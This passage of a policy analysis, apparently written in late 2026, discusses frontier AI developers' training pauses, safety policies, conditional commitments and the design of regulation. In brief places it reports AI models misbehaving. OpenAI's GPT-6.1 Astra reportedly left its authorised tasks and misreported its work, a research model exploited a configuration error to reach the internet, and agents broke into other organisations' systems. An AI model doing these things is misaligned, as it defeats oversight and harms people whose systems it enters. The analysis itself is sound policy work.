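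This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and rivals want to know why they lose them. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and he is describing his own company's success. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that rivals may overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits, because candidates have to show that they fit Anthropic's culture and may praise practices they care little about. Recruitment also seems likely to work better for some practices than for others, since a researcher who wants to work on the most capable model may prefer a company that never pauses.

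Mowshowitz's main objection, published on 2 December 2026, is that Anthropic's strategy starts two races at once. Anthropic stays near the frontier so that others will follow its example, which pushes them to improve their safety practices but also to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade-off. He also cites Amodei's concession that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its influence on safety while doing less to speed up the field.

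### Written safety policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out which dangerous capabilities the company would test for and what precautions each would require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. METR found three such policies to compare in August 2024 and 12 by December 2025.

Some of this was direct borrowing, and from more than one company. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. It also credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

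But Anthropic's example isn't the only explanation. OpenAI also credits METR's original proposal, and nine of the 12 policies appeared only after the promises at the Seoul summit. California's law now requires large frontier developers to have such a policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, in which it explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice.

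The most likely explanation is that Anthropic provided a working example, which made it easier for governments to ask every other developer for the same thing. Anthropic did have real influence, but much of it came through governments rather than through developers choosing to follow its example.

Rivals copied the written policy more closely than they copied the restraint. A policy puts little burden on a company until it stops the company from doing something, and not all of the 12 policies say when the company would halt development. Three don't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company can also write a policy mainly to satisfy a law. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did this to comply with California law, while still using its Responsible Scaling Policy to make its actual decisions.

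OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, may be another case of copying. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the change as echoing Anthropic's written "constitution" for its models. The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, though, and the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI its own reason to rethink how its models should behave.

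OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, but the evaluators have had narrower access than promised. Mowshowitz thinks this is partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### The pauses of 2026

Slowing down puts a developer at a disadvantage, so it is a better test of whether rivals follow. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Amodei was answering a critic, so he had a reason to stress the loss. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 in a similar way, but because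 the White House asked it to.

OpenAI's own pauses began after the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development, as its own framework required. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

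On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model as critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI released the model within days. The first warning had therefore delayed OpenAI for less than a month before it was ready to go ahead.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra did not stay reliably within its authorised tasks or report accurately on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

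The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But OpenAI still had other new products. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November.

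On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to safety work and is now increasing that number to well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress.

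The table sets these decisions beside what other companies released around the same time.

| When | What the developer held back | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | xAI's Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 were both out by 1 September |
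| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training again | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| October | OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was out that month |

### Did one pause cause another?

OpenAI and Anthropic could have slowed down in the same year without either influencing the other. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between 21 July and 18 September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A company that has just found such a problem has good reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals do.

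Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for a case of imitation, because it followed OpenAI's pauses and Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. The Business Times described it as echoing OpenAI's delays. But Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from theft and improve its model's alignment, and it had reason to want both regardless of what OpenAI did.

Google's releases are the clearest evidence against the idea that one leading developer's restraint strongly influences the others. Google had disclosed incidents of its own, yet it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site that isn't very reliable. But companies finish training a model some time before they release it, so if Google had delayed its next training run in November, its releases might not show the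 delay until 2027.

It is also hard for rivals to follow a pause they can't see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a business risk. The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But at the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress adds only 1.6 points, which is less than the index's margin of error, so a rival could not confirm the delay by testing Anthropic's next model.

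### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise of restraint that holds only if rivals also show restraint or the company making it has a sufficient lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written such commitments.

Many people had read Anthropic's original policy as a promise to pause, alone if necessary, whenever its safeguards weren't good enough, though Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy if rivals did not make similar commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead. The appendix was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

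Anthropic, quoted by PC Gamer, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports a second reason for the policy change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

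The second reason is a good one, and it applies to any company that judges its own models. The first depends on the size of the lead. A long pause by a developer with a small lead would let others set the pace, but a short pause by a developer with a large lead need not. Every developer can also make this argument, and if they all accept it, none will be the first to pause. Since only one company can be well ahead of all the others, a rule that binds only such a company would bind at most one developer at a time, and none in a close race.

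OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards instead of pauses. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
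- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Critics attacked this clause when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The clause has some logic, because if a rival has already made a dangerous capability freely available, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse may no longer change the outcome.

The least careful developer could become the reference point for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 out of 100 and a careless rival's scored 30. The third condition alone would let OpenAI, and any other company with the same clause, drop to 31. The first condition should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

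A promise to slow down if everyone else does has a different weakness, because a single refusal cancels it. Anthropic made such a pledge in June, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Such pledges could help sustain a general slowdown, but someone still has to start it. The November delay was stronger in this respect, since Anthropic didn't make it conditional on rivals' actions.

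Outsiders also have difficulty telling when a company has a significant lead. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in the public rankings when it disclosed the delay to investors in October. Two weeks later, Fable 5.2 put it about four months ahead at the recent rate of progress. Anthropic may well have known in October that it was ahead, but the public rankings did not show this.

### How much time a lead can buy

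Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead of the next developer and stops for *P* months, while everyone else carries on as before. Its lead is then *L* − *P* months, and if *P* is greater than *L*, it has fallen behind.

| Lead before the pause | After a six-week pause | After a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Nearly 2 weeks behind | 2 months behind |
| 2 months | 2 to 3 weeks ahead | 1 month behind |
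| 4 months | About 2½ months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 8 months | About 6½ months ahead | 5 months ahead |

A dangerous capability arrives when the first developer reaches it, so a pause by the leader alone delays it by the length of the pause or the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. If the leader is two months ahead, a six-week pause delays the capability by six weeks. A three-month pause delays it by only two months, because the rival then gets there first. In the third month, the leader loses its lead without delaying the capability any further.

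A pause uses up less of the leader's lead if rivals depend on the leader, for example by training on its models' answers. If the pause slowed them by a quarter, a six-week pause would use up only four and a half weeks of the lead.

A permanent precaution can delay a developer more than a pause. A developer that became 10 per cent slower would lose about five weeks of progress every year. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitored. Inference is only part of OpenAI's work, so this does not make the company 20 per cent slower, but the monitoring continues to use computing power after training resumes.

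Several developers can gain more time by holding back together than any of them can by holding back alone. The next table applies the same rule to Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026.

| Who pauses | Longest possible delay | Who catches up first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | None | Anthropic is already ahead |
| Anthropic alone | Under 1 month | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 4 months | Moonshot |
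| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta | 4 months | Moonshot |
| All of these, plus Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek | 9 months | Z.ai |

If Chinese models are as close behind as their scores suggest, adding Google, xAI and Meta to a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would gain no time, because Moonshot would catch up before any of those three did. That would change if Chinese models were further behind. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the gap were 12 months, a joint American pause could gain up to a year.

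The figures in the table also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's August pause may have delayed the frontier a little, even though the delay estimated from public scores is zero. During the pause, OpenAI was holding back Astra, which took the record as soon as it came out.

### Who can afford to pause?

A developer with a long lead can pause without losing first place, but few developers have a long lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless the leader also pauses, a developer in second place that pauses loses ground without delaying the frontier.

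Money seems to be less of an obstacle to a delay than competitive position. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, although Tech Trenches notes that some funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses that make a delay easier to pay for.

Even a developer with no lead can prevent accidents with its own systems. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If this works, OpenAI's agents can't break out of training and attack another company, whatever Google or Moonshot does.

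The September pause also helped some outsiders. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

A developer acting alone can do less to prevent misuse, because a rival may soon offer the same capability. By October, Anthropic judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Holding Mythos back could not prevent that, but it gave Anthropic's partners four months to strengthen their defences before the general release, even though no other developer had agreed to wait.

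## Which actors should AI safety rules apply to?

The strictest AI safety rules should apply to the companies that spend the most on developing AI, because accidents with the newest systems can begin inside those companies before they release anything. But a small company can build or adapt a dangerous model cheaply, so the rules also need to cover any developer whose model passes a set level of dangerous ability. California's and New York's laws set no such level, and the leading developers' proposals gave no figures for one.

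### Four kinds of threshold

Most rules use a threshold to select companies, applying extra duties to those above a set value of some quantity, such as revenue. The Federal Reserve, for example, supervises American banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes four kinds of threshold for AI by what they measure. The examples of what each could miss are not from that report.

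| What it measures | Example | A dangerous case it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | A small team with a very capable model |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | A model trained cheaply with newer methods |
| The model itself | Results on tests | An ability that nobody tested for |
| The model's impact | Number of users | An accident before release |

Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. But it would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased model did most of the damage. The California Report advises lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before they choose a threshold. It also recommends that they be able to change the measure, not just the number, as the technology changes.

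### How compute thresholds fail

Compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a rule that applied California's threshold to each model separately would have covered Grok 4 but neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which both scored higher with far less compute. California's law is harder to escape because it applies to any developer that has ever trained a model above the threshold.

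The problem gets worse every year, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Lawmakers could keep lowering the compute threshold, but the rules would then cover more and more companies whose models are not unusually capable.

Developers also get a growing share of their improvements after pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that pretraining was convenient for regulators because it uses huge amounts of chips and electricity, which they can track, and because "scaling laws" relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it let them roughly predict what the next model could do. Both advantages weaken when gains come from reinforcement learning or from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions.

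### Regulating the company

An entity-based rule applies to a company because of what the company is or how much it spends, regardless of the properties of any one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should regulate large developers this way, rather than particular models or their uses.

The incidents of 2026 support entity-based rules, which apply to companies rather than to individual models. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because of how OpenAI ran its tests, and a rule about finished models would have applied too late to prevent that. The company also affects whether thieves can steal a model's weights and whether managers ignore a warning from staff. Entity-based rules are also harder to evade by training several models that each stay just below a compute threshold.

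A revenue threshold would miss a research company that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 avoids this by also counting research spending. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review these figures at least once a year and eventually replace compute with a measure of capability, because it expects dangerous models to need less and less compute.

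A company could also try to stay under a revenue threshold by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue. California's law prevents this by adding in the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under the same control, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's. A start-up that is funded by a large company and rents that company's data centres, but isn't controlled by it, would still count as small.

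Fast followers are the hardest case for an entity-based rule. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget may be only a year behind, but if the leader spends $1 billion on research, a threshold set at that level would not cover the follower.

### Companies that adapt models

Many companies build products on someone else's model, and some people would regulate only these products. A law might set standards for medical chatbots and leave the underlying models alone. This approach does not address accidents during training or testing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that it can also make the products less safe if the standards are weak.

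In the paper's model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and a second adapts it into a product. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, and the first company decides how much safety to build in. Finally, the second company either adds more safety or abandons the deal, in which case neither earns anything.

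In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 1 of revenue, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety required | Safety built in by the model company | Safety of the finished product | Model company's profit | Product company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
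| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the product company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the product company | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model company | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the model company, 1 for the product company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the product company must reach 0.49, the model company can stop spending on safety, because the product company will make up the difference rather than lose the business. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule, and the model company's profit rises by almost a third. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a weak rule can reduce safety by up to a quarter.

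A strict rule on the product company alone makes the product safer but wipes out that company's profit. Rules on both companies achieve the same safety and leave both better off than with no rule. The companies can't achieve this with a simple promise, because once the model company has paid for its share, the product company gains by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

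The paper proves that at least one weak rule on the product company will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and costs follow this pattern. The effect is larger when the model company takes a bigger share. In another of the paper's examples, with three product companies, a rule on those companies alone made two of the three products less safe.

The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, that everyone obeys the law, and that the product company can't remove safety that the model company built in. All three are doubtful for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards, and a criminal won't pay extra for a safe model. It includes only one model company, so it also leaves out the race between developers. It is a good argument against combining weak rules for product companies with no rules for model companies, but it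 doesn't show how strict the rules should be.

Rules on suppliers have a more limited use here. A cloud company knows how much computing power each customer rents, so requiring it to report very large customers could reveal a developer that regulators had overlooked. These reports wouldn't reveal someone adapting a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Whom the law covers

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, but they combine it with other criteria in different ways.

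| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless they show that a model poses no systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53: frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
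| California's SB 53: large frontier developers | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, on much the same definition as California's | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

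The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than it needs to remove the model's safeguards.

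OpenAI and Anthropic have prepared documents for the California law, so they evidently think it applies to them. It probably applies to Google, Meta and xAI too, since each belongs to a corporate group with far more than $500 million in revenue and has probably trained a model above the law's training-compute threshold. The training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro is close to the EU's threshold but about a tenth of California's.

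Anthropic also supported a third state measure, Illinois' SB 315, which The Decoder describes as a transparency bill like the other two. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with frontier safety laws by August. A federal proposal keeps California's distinction between frontier developers and large ones, and adds a definition of independent organisations that would verify their work (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

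ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. This is a fair criticism of California's law, which mostly makes companies publish a plan and follow it, but less fair to the EU's, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks. California's penalties are also small for the companies concerned. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

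### A large developer and a small one

Suppose a conglomerate earns $50 billion a year, $2 billion of it from AI, and spends $3 billion on AI research. Its best model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is well over a year behind the frontier. Suppose also that a start-up with 40 employees earns $20 million a year and spends $60 million on research. It used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that is only a few months behind the frontier and very good at breaking into computers, and it plans to publish the weights.

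| Rule | Does it cover the conglomerate? | Does it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the Commission designates its model |
| California's and New York's laws | No | No |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Yes | No |
| Any company spending over $1 billion on AI research | Yes | No |
| Any developer whose model passes a test for dangerous abilities | No | Yes |

The start-up is far more likely to cause a disaster, yet only the last rule is sure to cover it. If it had used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU's presumption would apply, and so would California's basic duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it still wouldn't need a safety framework.

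There are reasons to keep the other rules alongside a test for dangerous abilities. The conglomerate has the money to reach the frontier within a year or two, and its security and testing practices are easier to improve before it gets there. A test also works only if someone runs it before the start-up publishes the weights. A government could offer a short free test to any developer that plans to publish a model no more than about a year behind the frontier, and reserve the expensive duties for developers that spend heavily or fail the test. For a weakest-link risk such as the misuse of open weights, the free test might well prevent more harm than another audit of a market leader.

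### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, in the same essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
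- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability if safety had not kept up. An agency would set the levels.

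Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that obey it would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He would make the rules compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

The first principle is clearly better than rules that take effect when a model is released, because it would have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. The fifth comes closest to the test that the start-up needs, but Amodei gives no figures for it, and a rule limited to frontier companies might not apply to the start-up anyway.

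The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each new model before its developer uses it for its own research. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. Few leading companies could wait 60 to 90 days alone without being overtaken, so it makes sense to bind every frontier company at once. But if a frontier company sold its new model during the wait, a smaller company outside the rules could use that model for its own research while the developer could not.

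Other critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so official approval could make dangerous work look respectable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game.

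Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked the essay but said that Anthropic's lobbying contradicted it. By his account, the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Anthropic could answer him by backing a bill that contains all five principles.

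### The Altman–Brockman memo

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if developers succeed in aligning it, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. At each new capability threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further.

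A threshold of this kind would apply to any developer that reached it, whatever its size. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. They cite OpenAI's September pause, which the company had to decide on without knowing what standards its rivals were following. They would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, since monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

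They would rely mainly on perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", but would also use other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Perplexity would be hard to write into law. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and developers do this in different ways. If a model has a perplexity of 16 per word and splits every word into two tokens, its perplexity per token is only 4, although its predictions are no better. The choice of test text also changes the result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are difficult to compare between developers and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες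 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity, but outsiders can't verify it because the figures come from internal code.

A regulator could solve part of this by running every model on the same secret text and measuring the results per character instead of per token. That method would still miss the gains from reasoning, so the regulator would need to test what models can do. The memo also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Amodei's plan is more useful here because it gives regulators the power to block a model.

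### Regulatory capture and fixed costs

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had been accusing Anthropic of pursuing it since October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. In an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, Sacks says compliance imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

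A fixed audit cost would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If an audit costs every company $20 million a year, it takes 4 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.03 per cent at Anthropic, based on its recent revenue rate. Real assessments may cost much more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, puts Anthropic's contract with Accenture, one of its evaluators, at $1 billion over five years, or an average of $200 million a year. That would be 40 per cent of the smaller company's revenue, although a smaller company would presumably need a smaller assessment.

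But start-ups bear the cost only if the rules apply to them, and Amodei's plan exempts companies behind the frontier. A maker of small custom models would also be far below the thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal. Sacks wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). If he is right, a law that covers only the frontier would burden the two companies he accuses of wanting it.

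But some small models are dangerous, and the exemption leaves them out. Axios answered Sacks by pointing to models that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A narrow law spares start-ups the cost of compliance but also exempts the most careless of them, while a broad law gives the largest companies the advantage Sacks fears. A cheap test for all developers, with expensive duties only for those that fail it or spend the most, would reduce both problems. If those duties rose gradually with spending, a growing company would not face the whole cost as soon as it crossed a threshold.

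Companies can also capture the officials who enforce a law. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. A regulator with the power to block AI models could likewise protect existing companies from new competitors. In August Sacks predicted a similar problem with a proposed "self-regulatory organisation", an industry body that would regulate AI companies under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA regulates American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said the delays would let China win.

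The legal site Lawfare replies that every kind of regulation risks capture and stifling rules, and that good design can limit both. All frontier developers would have to obey the body's rules, and any of them could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Appeals protect companies from overly harsh treatment but do less for the public when the body is too lenient, so the supervising agency would also need the power to tighten the rules.

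The choice of evaluators raises a similar concern. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found that organisation, is now an Anthropic employee, and his wife is the company's president. This doesn't show that METR's work is biased, but it is a good reason for a government to choose or license the evaluators and make them disclose such ties, which Amodei's second principle would allow.

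Townhall would rely on liability instead, because a company's liability grows with the harm its products do, whereas an audit costs every company the same. Liability works best against rich companies. If the start-up with $20 million in revenue caused $10 billion of damage, it would go bankrupt and its victims would get almost nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful than it gives Google. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises a different combination, proposed by Dean Ball, in which a market of licensed private bodies would set safety standards. Developers who chose to join would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, but a careless developer with nothing to lose in court would have little reason to join.

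### A ban on superintelligent AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think rules for frontier companies are not enough. Their bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules and begun reviewing models. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Some employees of leading developers have endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when it appeared in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

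When Amodei published his five principles, Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. To address that risk, the bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of US foreign policy, pursued through international agreements and export controls. But the domestic pause would take effect whether or not those agreements were in place. Unless China joined or the export controls worked much better than they have so far, the pause could delay frontier AI only by the length of the American lead.

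One advantage of the ban over the other proposals is that it doesn't exempt small companies, so start-ups would have to obey it just as Google would. It could therefore prevent a weakest-link disaster within the United States if the government could find everyone who broke it.

The sponsors have given differing definitions of superintelligence. Their summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the version in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, AI must exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover any system able to disempower humanity. A prosecutor might argue that some models on sale in 2026 already met the first definition, while a developer could dispute for years whether any model met the second.

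The temporary pause also needs a definition of "advanced AI", which could mean a handful of frontier models or thousands of adapted ones. The new agency would have to choose a threshold, which would raise the same difficulties as California's or the EU's. If the threshold depended on what a model can do, someone would have to test the model early enough for the law to stop it.

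## Would fewer leading developers be safer than many?

Merging the leading AI developers would probably make accidents less likely, but it would also make it easier for whoever ran the merged project to seize power. On present evidence, having a handful of developers seems safer than having a single project, as long as governments, rivals and outside researchers can check them. Governments can influence how many developers there are because they rule on mergers, fund large projects and control who may buy advanced chips.

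### The case for fewer

Developers find it easier to reach an agreement, and to check that everyone is keeping it, when there are fewer of them. If each one inspected all the others, three developers would need six inspections and ten would need 90. Each extra developer is also one more that might break the agreement.

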